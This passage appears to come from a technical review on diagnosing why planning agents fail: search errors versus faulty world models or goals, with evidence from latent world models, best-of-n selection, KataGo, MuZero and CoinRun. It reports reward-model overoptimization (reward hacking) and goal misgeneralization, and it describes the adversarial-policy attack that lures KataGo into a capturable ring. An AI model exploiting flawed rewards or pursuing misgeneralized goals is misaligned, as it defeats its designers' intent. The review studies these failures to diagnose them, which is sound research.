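Swapping in the true dynamics or a better goal doesn't change the planner, so an engineer may blame a learned part for failures that a better search would have avoided. Changing only the planner guards against this mistake. The engineer may also misjudge how much an error matters, because two world models with the same average error can lead to very different plans. To measure the effect, researchers can start with a perfect model and add errors of a known size.

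### Same model, same goal, different planner

Yin and colleagues took three published world models, DINO-WM, DDP-WM and JEPA-WMs, and changed only how CEM samples its plans. Each model kept its own goal cost. The new planner compared as many plans as the old one and replanned as often.

If the old planner fails in 20 episodes out of 100 and the new one fails in 12, at least 8 of the old planner's failures are search errors, because the new planner avoided them with the same world model and cost. A third planner might show that there are more. The argument works only if the new planner has no extra knowledge of the task. Yin and colleagues rule out planners that consult a simulator or a second learned model, because these could reach the goal without using the world model.

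The change to the sampling follows from how the models were trained. DINO-WM and DDP-WM take actions in blocks of five. In the Push-T training data, neighbouring actions are similar (their correlation is 0.87), so a typical block pushes steadily in one direction. The released CEM planner draws the five actions independently, so pushes in different directions largely cancel out. If each action has a standard deviation of 1, the block's average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45, compared with 0.89 in the training data. The new planner draws one action per block and repeats it five times, so the average also has a standard deviation of 1.

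| World model | Episodes | Failures, released planner | Failures, new planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 450 | 28 | 10 |
| DDP-WM | 450 | 36 | 18 |
| JEPA-WMs | 288 | 71 | 33 |
| All three | 1,188 | 135 | 61 |

The new planner avoided 74 of the 135 failures, or 55%. Allowing for chance, Yin and colleagues estimate with 95% confidence that at least 38% of the failures were search errors. The planner avoided a larger share of failures on the two navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze, where failures fell from 70 to 18, than on Push-T, where they fell from 65 to 43.

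On Wall, the new sampling removed 11 of DINO-WM's 13 failures. Replacing DINO-WM's dynamics with DDP-WM's while keeping the old planner removed only 2, so an engineer who worked only on the dynamics would have fixed few of the failures.

The gain depended on how widely the planner explored. When the new planner started with the old standard deviation of 0.45, DDP-WM failed 44 times, compared with 36 with the released planner. Widening the old independent sampling cut DDP-WM's failures from 36 to 14 but raised those of JEPA-WMs from 71 to 99. Testing only one alternative planner can therefore miss search errors that another would reveal.

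Yin and colleagues call the 61 remaining failures, which no planner could avoid, "model error", but by "model" they mean both the world model and its cost. Their method can identify failures caused by the search, but it can't tell whether the rest come from the dynamics or the goal.

### Search errors that are also exploitation

A planner can fail because it never samples a good plan, or because it finds a bad plan that the world model overrates. Yin and colleagues count either failure as search error if another planner would have avoided it. The second kind is also model exploitation, so a large search error doesn't mean the world model is sound.

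Another planner, NG, provides a clear case. It carries out the single candidate with the best score, rather than the average of the best candidates as CEM does. Repeating each action five times helped NG on Wall and PointMaze but lowered its successes on Push-T from 52 to 34 out of 96.

To find out why, they examined the first 24 Push-T tasks. They compared the cost the model predicted for each chosen plan with the cost of the state the plan actually reached, using the same encoder and formula for both.

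| Planner, with repeated actions | Successes out of 24 | Median predicted cost | Median real cost | Movements outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 21 | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.7% |
| NG | 6 | 0.132 | 0.535 | 35.4% |

The real cost of NG's plans was about four times the predicted cost. Five identical actions can carry the pusher a long way, and more than a third of NG's five-action movements were outside the range of the training data. CEM's averaging kept its plans almost entirely within that range, where the predictions were accurate.

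CEM solved most of these tasks with the same model and cost, so most of NG's failures count as search errors. But those failures also required a wrong prediction, so a more accurate world model might have prevented them too. To tell exploitation from a failure to find good plans, an engineer has to both change the planner and replay the chosen plan.

### The dispute over TwoRoom

Two studies disagree about why CEM fails in TwoRoom, although both used LeWorldModel with 300 candidates per round and 30 rounds. Gao and colleagues blame the search, because in nearly all the episodes that failed under true dynamics, neither of the two candidate sets they logged contained one that reached the goal. You and colleagues blame the cost, because most of the failures disappeared when they replaced it and kept the same search.

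Gao and colleagues also prove that a limited search can fail even with a perfect model. Suppose the successful plans occupy a disc of radius 0.001, placed at random in a square with sides of length 1, and the cost is the same everywhere outside the disc. Then 9,000 guesses and a final choice have at most a 2.8% chance of hitting the disc. The proof depends on the cost being uniform outside the disc. In TwoRoom the cost does vary, and the variation sometimes misleads the search.

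Both explanations may be right, because a misleading cost can steer CEM away from the doorway in its early rounds and leave it with no successful candidates. The logs are consistent with this account. When a set contained any goal-reaching candidates, they made up about 93–95% of it. A first round of random plans would be unlikely to reach the goal that often, so the candidates were probably logged after the search had settled on one destination. We can't tell from the logs what earlier rounds discarded. When a goal-reaching candidate was present in TwoRoom, the cost ranked one first 99.6% of the time, but a cost that is nearly zero at the goal would do that even if it misranked plans that get only partway there.

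Gao and colleagues tried two remedies with the learned dynamics. One started the search from a similar demonstration instead of from zero. The other added a score from a second network, trained on demonstrations to judge which actions suit a given start and goal. The table shows success rates over 600 episodes per task.

| Cost | Start of the search | TwoRoom | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | Zero | 87.7% | 66.2% |
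| Latent distance | Demonstration | 98.2% | 88.3% |
| Latent distance and action score | Zero | 98.8% | 76.8% |
| Latent distance and action score | Demonstration | 99.2% | 94.7% |

In TwoRoom, changing either the start of the search or the cost function removed most of the failures, so these results don't distinguish between the two explanations. On Cube, a better starting point helped more than the extra score. Both remedies also add knowledge from demonstrations through a second learned model. Neither improvement would count as evidence of search error under Yin and colleagues' rules.

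More rounds of search didn't help Gao and colleagues' ordinary planner, which succeeded in 94% of one set of 50 TwoRoom episodes with 15 rounds and 90% with 30 or 60. The search could still be at fault, because extra rounds are of little use once CEM has narrowed its samples to the wrong region.

TwoRoom is simple enough to allow a perfect search, which would settle the question. The dot's position determines the whole image, and You and colleagues have already calculated the cost at 1,882 positions. An engineer could check every position the dot can reach within one rollout, move it to the one with the lowest cost, and repeat. If the dot reaches the goal, CEM's failure was a search error. If it gets stuck, the cost is at fault, because no search could find a position with a lower cost within that horizon.

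The answer probably depends on the distance to the goal. When the goal is 25 steps away, a single rollout can reach it, so a perfect search would find it and the failures are strictly search errors. When the goal is 75 steps away, no single rollout can reach it, and even a perfect search may choose a spot where the cost is misleadingly low. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) gives separate evidence that latent distance is unreliable far from the goal. The distance reliably distinguished moving forward from moving backward close to the goal, but ten blocks of actions away it did no better than chance in every environment except Cube.

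Neither side reports a perfect search. An easier test would be to give LeWorldModel the planner that repeats its actions, while keeping the latent distance and the budget the same. LeWorldModel also takes actions in blocks of five, and Gao and colleagues' planner samples them independently, so this setup may have the same weakness. Any failures that the repeating planner avoided would be search errors at the original budget. Recording the candidates from the first round onwards would show whether the cost function had led the planner to discard plans that went through the doorway.

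### Accurate models that plan badly

To learn how much harm a given prediction error does, researchers have to compare models whose errors differ in a known way, because changing the planner can't show this. Lambert, Amos and colleagues made an early attempt in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), training 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of the half-cheetah. They compared each model's likelihood, the probability it assigns to recorded transitions, with the reward a CEM planner earned using it.

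Models that assigned a higher likelihood to recordings of expert behaviour tended to achieve higher reward, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data covering the whole range of states. Lambert and colleagues call this problem *objective mismatch*. Training makes predictions accurate on average, but planning requires them to be accurate wherever they affect the choice of action.

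They then took a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and deliberately made it worse, adjusting only the last layer of the network, which holds about 1% of its parameters. An automatic search looked for changes that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. A model with a good likelihood can therefore still lead to poor planning. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the search was designed to find one.

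### Adding errors to a perfect model

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, controlled both the size and the location of the errors. They built an 8 × 8 grid with a wall down one column. An agent had to pick up a key, open the door in the wall and reach a goal on the other side within 60 steps.

Twelve numbers describe the state. Six affect the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe a colour, a bit that flips at every step, and two moving objects that have no effect on anything else. The model applies the true rules and then adds random noise to its prediction. Errors build up over a rollout because each noisy prediction is the input to the next.

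There were no other errors. The planner tried every possible sequence of up to four moves, used the true reward, and looked up the exact value of the state at the end of each sequence. This table shows a selection of the 48 combinations tested, with 300 episodes for each.

| Noise on the six relevant numbers | Noise on the six irrelevant numbers | Total error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 97% |
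| 0 | 0.3 | 0.151 | 97% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.864 | 97% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.030 | 97% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.059 | 85% |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 37% |

The models with total errors of 0.151 and 0.152 were almost equally accurate on average, but one succeeded 97% of the time and the other 37%. A model with about twelve times as much error also succeeded 97% of the time, because all of its error was in numbers the planner never used.

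That part of the result was certain in advance because the planner was built to ignore those six numbers. If a planner instead compares whole latents with a goal image, a wrongly predicted shadow changes the distance to the goal.

Small errors in the relevant numbers didn't reduce success, probably because the planner rounded each predicted position to the nearest square. Larger errors put the agent or the key in the wrong square, and could also make the planner wrong about whether the agent was carrying the key. The experiment added noise to positions and to yes-or-no facts like this one together, so it can't show which kind of error mattered more.

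Wang and colleagues also varied the planner's depth between one, two and four moves. Errors in the irrelevant numbers were harmless at every depth, but errors in the relevant ones did more damage at greater depths. They attribute this to noise accumulating over the rollout. However, a deeper search also compares more plans, with 4 at a depth of one and 256 at a depth of four. Each plan had its own random noise, so the planner had more chances to pick one that looked good by luck. Comparing only 4 of the 256 four-move plans would separate the two effects.

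### When the task changes

In a second version of the task, the colour showed which of two squares was the goal, and the other square was a hazard that ended the episode with a penalty. Wang and colleagues compared two models with similar amounts of noise, with the noise in the colour for one and in the flipping bit for the other.

| Noise on | Total error | Success, original task | Success, two-goal task |
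|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.310 | 97% | 82% |
| Flipping bit | 0.333 | 97% | 97% |

Wang and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the models' rankings, although the two models tied on the original task. On the new task, the model with less total error did worse, and the agent using it walked into the hazard in 35 of 240 episodes.

The model was the same in both tasks, and the new reward was correct. A world-model error can be harmless until the goal changes. Because the failures began when the goal changed, an engineer might mistakenly blame the new goal.

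Knowing which predictions matter is also difficult outside an artificial grid. When Wang and colleagues tried to estimate which ones matter from data, their method assigned about 40% of the importance to numbers that had no effect on the task. Even when the relevant numbers were known, the error in them wasn't enough to rank seven trained networks. The network with the smallest such error succeeded only 4% of the time, because its rollouts drifted away from the training data.

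A small average error can also hide a large error on a rare event. One network had learned from random movements, during which the agent seldom picked up the key. Its average errors were small, but when the agent picked up the key, the network predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying", well below the 0.5 needed to open the door. Every imagined route through the wall therefore failed, and the agent never reached the goal.

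### Adding matching errors to the goal

Wang and colleagues kept the reward and the values exact, so their experiment covers only errors in the learned dynamics. A full comparison would also add errors of a matching size to the goal while keeping the dynamics exact, and would increase the search in both cases. *Goodhart in the Planner* increased the search with faulty goals, but those goals came from training, so nobody had set the size of their errors in advance.

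The same grid would suit the missing experiment. In one version, the model would predict the wrong next square in certain places, and the reward would be correct. In another, the predictions would be correct, but the learned goal would score certain squares too high or too low. The errors should stay fixed across rollouts in both versions. If they changed with every rollout in only one version, any difference in the results might come from that change rather than from the type of error.

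The sizes are difficult to match because one error is measured in squares and the other in points of reward. Both can be measured by their effect on a plan's score. The engineer could try the same random plans in both versions and adjust the errors until the scores were typically wrong by the same amount. Matching the error on every plan would defeat the purpose, because the planner would then get identical scores in both versions and choose the same plans.

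The engineer should then expand the search in two separate ways, by comparing more plans of the same length and by comparing the same number of longer plans. After each search, the engineer carries out the chosen plan and scores the real outcome with the learned goal.

In the earlier example, the cube plans are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 2 cm, so we can precisely predict the effect of comparing more plans.

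| Plans compared | Predicted distance, either error | Learned goal's reading of the real outcome, world-model error | Learned goal's reading of the real outcome, goal error | Real distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.9 cm | 20 cm | 16.9 cm | 20 cm |
| 100 | 15.0 cm | 20 cm | 15.0 cm | 20 cm |
| 1,000 | 13.5 cm | 20 cm | 13.5 cm | 20 cm |

The two versions differ only in the learned goal's reading of the real outcome.

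Other changes should also affect the two versions differently:

- **Longer plans:** The upper limit on the effect of world-model errors grows faster with the horizon than the limit for goal errors. The experiment would show whether real errors follow the same pattern.
- **Replanning:** A new observation corrects a wrong prediction about where the agent is, but a faulty goal gives the real state the same wrong score each time. Replanning should therefore help more with world-model errors, unless the model repeats the same mistake at every attempt.
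- **A new, correct goal:** This removes a goal error completely. A world-model error stays, and may do more harm or less than before.

A third version should contain both errors. Because the engineer would know exactly what was wrong, this version would test the diagnostic methods. If replaying plans and swapping parts couldn't identify the injected errors, there would be little reason to trust those methods on a trained system.

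Two errors matched in typical size on random plans may still differ greatly on the plans that a search finds, as Lutter and colleagues' ball and cup task suggests. Suppose the world-model version had many small errors and the goal version had one large false reward. The goal version might collapse as the search grew, but only because its error was rare and large. To avoid this problem, the engineer would need to test each pattern, many small errors and a few large ones, in both the world model and the goal.

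## Systems whose dynamics are known exactly

In some systems, the dynamics are known exactly, so researchers can rule out world-model errors without replacing a learned model. For example, when a language model adds a word to an answer, the result is the old text plus that word, and in Go, the rules determine the new position after a program places a stone.

### Choosing the best of many answers

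The simplest way to search with a language model is *best-of-n selection*. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model trained on preferences scores them all, and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. The program compares finished answers, so it doesn't need to predict anything, and it always finds the top-scoring one. If the chosen answers get worse as n grows, the fault must be in the reward model.

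Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then chose answers with the small models and scored those answers with the gold model.

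The gold score first rose with n and then fell, following the curve

R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far selection shifts the answers from the language model's usual output, while α and β depend on the reward model. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Answers compared (n) | d | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
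| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it at n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell less.

As with the cube plans, selection among independent Gaussian errors can't explain the fall by itself. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think the fall happens mainly because strong selection finds answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. World models fail in the same way when a planner goes outside the training data.

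More recently, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for ordinary best-of-n selection, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested each on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For each model, they recorded the largest gain in gold score at any number of answers.

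This peak gain rose very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On such a curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes from the first 17-fold increase in data, and the other half requires a further 29-fold increase. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

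They also prove an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the limit on how far selection may shift the answers (d² in the earlier formula), M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.001, then 3,000 comparisons limit the gain to about 2.0σ, and 300,000 limit it to about 3.6σ, however many answers the program samples. Missing information about the goal limits the gain in this case. The proof assumes Gaussian rewards, but the gold scores the researchers examined were somewhat skewed.

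Both experiments use a reward model as the standard of quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that this leaves out a second source of error, the difference between the labels people give and what they want.

### When the text has effects elsewhere

World-model error can be ruled out only if an answer's quality depends on its text alone, as it does when a gold model scores it. Suppose instead that the answers are instructions for a robot arm. The reward model gives the highest score to "push the cube hard to the left", but when the arm follows this instruction, it knocks the cube off the table. The reward model may have been trained to favour the right outcome but have wrongly learned that a hard push achieves it. In that case, its score includes a wrong prediction about where the cube will end up.

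The same problem arises when a language model writes commands for a computer to run, or when the quality of a conversation depends on how a person replies. The text's next state is still known exactly, but the outcome that matters occurs outside the text.

### KataGo's blind spot

In Go, the rules and the winning condition are known exactly. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible moves one position at a time. A policy network suggests which moves to explore, and a value network estimates the chance of winning from each new position. The number of *visits* measures how much the program searches before each move.

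Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. The opponent loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing well. The table shows its results against KataGo's strongest network at the time.

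| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search clearly helped, although the last two rows differ by only five games, which could be due to chance.

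The goal can't explain the loss, because KataGo trained to win under the same rules by which it lost. The value network was badly wrong. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Because the rules were exact, a search that followed the right moves far enough would find the capture, but the value network did little to direct the search toward those moves.

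KataGo's assumption about how its opponent would play may also have contributed. The rules determine the position after each reply, but not which reply the opponent will choose. Programs trained by self-play use their own policy network to predict those replies, so KataGo's search may spend few visits on the attacker's strange moves. Mispredicting a reply is close to a world-model error, since the next position KataGo faces depends on that reply. An engineer could separate this cause from errors in the value network by giving the search the attacker's real policy and leaving the value network unchanged.

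### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original attacker almost stopped winning. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against a May 2023 KataGo network using 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games when the network used 100,000 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against later networks and two other defences. One defence alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer. All four attacks in the table use a ring of stones. The figure for the December 2023 network comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work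 by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 27% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

Each row has a different attacker, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. The benefit of search also depended on the attack. Another attacker beat the network from the nine-round defence in 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. An engineer who tested only that attacker might have concluded that search had solved the problem.

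The vision transformer's losses show that the weakness isn't specific to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that trains only against itself may never explore the positions that would correct its value estimates.

### MuZero in Go and Atari

The Go program AlphaZero plans by tree search using the exact rules of the game. MuZero, a later relative, uses a similar search with a learned world model instead of the rules. This model predicts only rewards, values and policies, so it does not have to represent the board. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) compared the two programs.

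MuZero and AlphaZero had both trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move in Go. When the researchers allowed up to 10 seconds, MuZero still matched AlphaZero. If MuZero's learned dynamics had contained errors that a longer search could easily exploit, it should have played worse than AlphaZero.

The result doesn't show that the learned dynamics were perfect. The two programs had different networks, and MuZero slightly outplayed AlphaZero at the standard search length, so better value estimates could have hidden some errors in the dynamics. The researchers also measured strength in ordinary games, and KataGo was superhuman by that standard too.

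MuZero trained on 57 Atari games with 50 simulated paths per search. Its average score rose slightly as searches grew to about 100 paths, levelled off, and then fell a little with much longer searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues say this is presumably because the learned model is less accurate in Atari than in Go, but they couldn't check because they didn't run the Atari searches with a perfect simulator. MuZero's policy network also played well with almost no search, which left less for planning to improve.

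*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) supports their explanation. It studied versions of MuZero also trained to reconstruct the board or screen from a latent, and found better latents in two board games than in three Atari games. Predictions generally became less accurate over longer simulations, though planning corrected some of the errors.

### The same agent with learned and true dynamics

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) took MuZero agents trained on seven tasks, including two Atari games and three simulated robots, and replaced the learned model with the real simulator. The agents had trained with 10 to 50 simulations per search. Increasing this to 625 lowered the median reward by 4.7 percentage points with the learned model, but raised it by about 2 with the real simulator.

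This suggests that errors in the learned model did some harm, but accurate predictions helped surprisingly little. In Ms. Pacman, the simulator more than doubled the reward, but it also gave the agent hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. A learned model with only the screen as input could not have provided this information, however accurate it was.

The researchers also replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn instead of following the policy network's suggestions. Rewards collapsed, even with the real simulator. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the agent did much worse when it tried each of the five actions once and chose the one with the highest value than when it followed its policy network without search. Since the simulator was exact, the value function must have caused the collapse. It had learned mostly from actions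 the policy favoured, and its estimates were unreliable for the others.

Tests on new mazes in a simplified version of Ms. Pacman showed both kinds of error. With the learned model, the reward rose slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the real simulator, it began to fall only at 3,125. The true dynamics allowed a much longer search before the reward fell, but errors in the value function and policy eventually lowered it too.

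He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, removed the value network to examine the learned model by itself. They trained MuZero to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft, and play the Atari game Breakout. For every sequence of four or eight actions from sampled states, they compared the reward the model predicted with the reward the sequence earned. The error was small for sequences that MuZero often chose and larger for those it rarely chose. In the first two tasks, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later, so planning with these models would have had trouble finding those policies.

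They then searched with the learned model, both with and without guidance from the policy network, scoring positions by random rollouts instead of the value network. With guidance, search did better than the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though the true model allowed much larger gains. Without guidance, search with the learned model did poorly on the pole task and failed completely on the other two.

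This supports Spieler and Behnke's suggestion that a stored policy protects a planner by keeping it near familiar actions. In the pole task, guided searches had smaller prediction errors than unguided ones. In Breakout, though, removing the guidance did no more damage with the learned model than with the true one, so the learned model may not have caused the failure there.

A policy network can therefore hide errors in the world model and the value function by steering the search away from them. KataGo's losses suggest that an opponent can defeat this protection by deliberately playing moves to which the policy network gives a low probability.

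Neither study isolates the dynamics completely. MuZero's learned model predicts both latent states and rewards, and the real simulator replaces both. Some of the improvement could come from correcting the learned reward, which is part of the goal. An engineer could separate the two effects by using the simulator's states with MuZero's predicted rewards.

### Why text, Go and Atari are hard to compare

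More search eventually made answers worse in text, made KataGo harder to beat in Go, and stopped helping MuZero in Atari. The decline in text can be attributed to a faulty goal, because only n, the number of sampled answers, changes. The differences between domains may be due to the faulty goal in text, exact rules in Go and faulty dynamics in Atari, but the domains also differ in several other ways, so the comparison alone can't establish this.

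Go has an exact goal as well as exact dynamics, and either could explain why search helps. A long enough search can reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the true result, which replaces any mistaken value estimate. Best-of-n selection has no such correction, because sampling more answers gives the reward model no new information about quality.

The searches also combine scores differently. Best-of-n selection picks the answer with the highest score, so one badly overrated answer is enough to make it choose wrongly. Monte Carlo tree search averages the values along many paths, which reduces the effect of a single overestimate. In text generation, an engineer could test how much this matters by averaging the scores of several reward models before choosing an answer.

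Another difference is that a few frames of an Atari game may not show everything that affects what happens next, whereas a Go program can see the whole board. MuZero also trained with 50 simulations per search in Atari and 800 in Go, so its networks learned from much deeper searches in Go.

A cleaner comparison would test four Go programs that use the same search method. Each would search with either the exact rules or learned dynamics, and at the end of a game would receive either the true result or the output of a network trained to identify the winner. If more search made play worse only when the network supplied the result, the error would be in the goal, and if it did so only with learned dynamics, the error would be in the world model.

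The experiment should also include attackers like the one that beat KataGo, because ordinary games can miss a weakness that only an unusual opponent exposes. When an attacker beat a program with learned dynamics, the engineer could return to the positions before the losing moves and search again with the exact rules, keeping the same policy and value networks. If the program then avoided the trap, errors in its learned dynamics had contributed to the loss. If it still fell into the trap, exact rules alone would not have prevented the loss, and the value network, the policy network and the amount of search would remain possible causes.

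## Agents whose goal and world model are not separate parts

To replace MuZero's learned dynamics with a simulator, an engineer has to know which network to replace. Many trained agents, including language models, are a single network that turns observations into actions, with no labelled part that predicts the next state or scores it. An engineer can still change such an agent's surroundings and watch what it does, read and edit the activity inside the network, or train it further to change its beliefs.

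### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, beside a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

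The agent may have learned to seek the end of the level, or it may have learned to seek the coin while expecting to find it at the end, where the coin had always been. The second would be a false belief rather than a goal error. In a further test, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. An agent that expected the coin beside the wall should have stopped there, but the result doesn't rule out an agent that expects the coin somewhere further to the right.

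The wall test also showed that the agent's actions did not match its value estimates. Training had used a critic, or value function, alongside the network that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, but the agent ran straight past them. The critic's estimates did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. This doesn't settle the question either, because an agent could learn from those levels that the coin matters or that it can be anywhere.

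### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues also wanted a formal way to tell a competent agent with the wrong goal from an incompetent one. They adapted a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) that compares two explanations of a system's path through an environment. The system is either a *device*, which follows a fixed rule mapping inputs to outputs, or an *agent*, which acts to maximise some reward function. The test calculates how probable the path is under each explanation, averaging over many possible rules or reward functions, and then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

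The test of this used paths through a small grid, with one possible reward function for each square the system could reach. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | As an agent | As a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
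| Gets stuck when the start moves | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |

The test correctly classifies the second path as competent pursuit of something, and the low reward shows that it was the wrong thing. But the explanations it compares differ only in the reward function or the fixed rule. A system that seeks the goal but wrongly represents it as still in its old place would take the same path, so the test would classify that system as seeking the old square.

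If false beliefs were added to the list of explanations, the two accounts would tie, and the choice between them would depend on the prior, as it did with the levers. Other false beliefs could make a system look incompetent. If it wrongly treats an open corridor as blocked, its detour may not be a good route to any square, so the test may classify it as a device.

Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments.

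### Lowering the value of an outcome

Psychologists who study animal learning have long faced a similar problem, since they can't remove a rat's goal and install another. According to *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, an action traditionally counts as goal-directed if it depends on the current value of its outcome and on the causal link between the action and the outcome. Experimenters can test these two dependencies separately in the same animal.

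*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes two tests. In *outcome devaluation*, a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then gives it its fill of one of the two and lets it choose between the lever and the chain. In *contingency degradation*, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food starts getting the same food whether it presses or not. If the rat has been using the link between pressing and food, it presses less.

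Experimenters give no rewards during the choice after devaluation, because otherwise the rat could learn from new experience that one action now leads to something it doesn't want.

Suppose an agent should pull lever B to get a coin, but instead pulls lever A, which releases a gem. Devaluation can distinguish a goal error from a world-model error here. Assume both prizes have some value to the agent at first, and an experimenter can make either one worthless.

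| Change | Seeks coins, levers reversed | Seeks gems, knows the levers | Pulls A out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins become worthless | Switches to B | Stays with A | Stays with A |
| Gems become worthless | Stays with A | Switches to B | Stays with A |

The coin-seeker expects lever A to release a coin, so it loses its reason to pull A only when coins lose their value. The last column describes an agent whose choice doesn't depend on either prize. Extensively trained rats can behave this way. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) reports that they often keep pressing for food they no longer want, while moderately trained rats press less.

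Contingency degradation shows that an animal uses a link between action and outcome, but that link could be wrong. A protocol in *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior* comes closer to testing whether the link is accurate. After the first devaluation test, the experimenters swapped which lever earned which food, retrained the rats for five days and devalued each food again. A rat that then avoided the lever that used to earn the devalued food would be acting on an outdated model of the levers, even though it valued the foods correctly.

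Experimenters can check a person's world model directly. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* describes a task in which participants tilt a vending machine left or right to get two different snacks. They must correctly answer six questions in a row about which tilt gives which snack before the experimenters tell them that one snack is now worth less. Someone who then shows no preference for the more valuable snack had the right causal knowledge at the start and has heard the new values. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* adds that a person may have both kinds of information but fail to combine them, which would resemble a search error in a planner.

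### Changing one reward in an artificial agent

A neural network has no appetite to satisfy, so researchers have to change the reward and let the agent learn about the change. van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed such a test, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, far apart. The test runs in three phases:

1. The agent trains everywhere, with a reward of 4 at T1 and 2 at T2. From most places, the best policy is to go to T1.
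2. The reward at T1 falls to 1. The agent now always starts close to T1, behind a one-way passage, so it experiences the new reward but nothing else.
3. The agent starts from elsewhere. If it combines the new reward with what it already knows about the environment, it should go straight to T2.

The score, called *regret*, adds up the share of test runs that fail to reach T2 in time at each training step of the third phase. An agent that failed every run for 1,000 steps and half of them for the next 1,000 would have a regret of 1,500. In a small grid, an agent that learned a one-step model and replanned fully at every step had a regret of zero.

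The researchers then tested MuZero on a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill. Its best regret was about 2,200, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a model-free method. MuZero was therefore much better at using the new information, but still some way from ideal.

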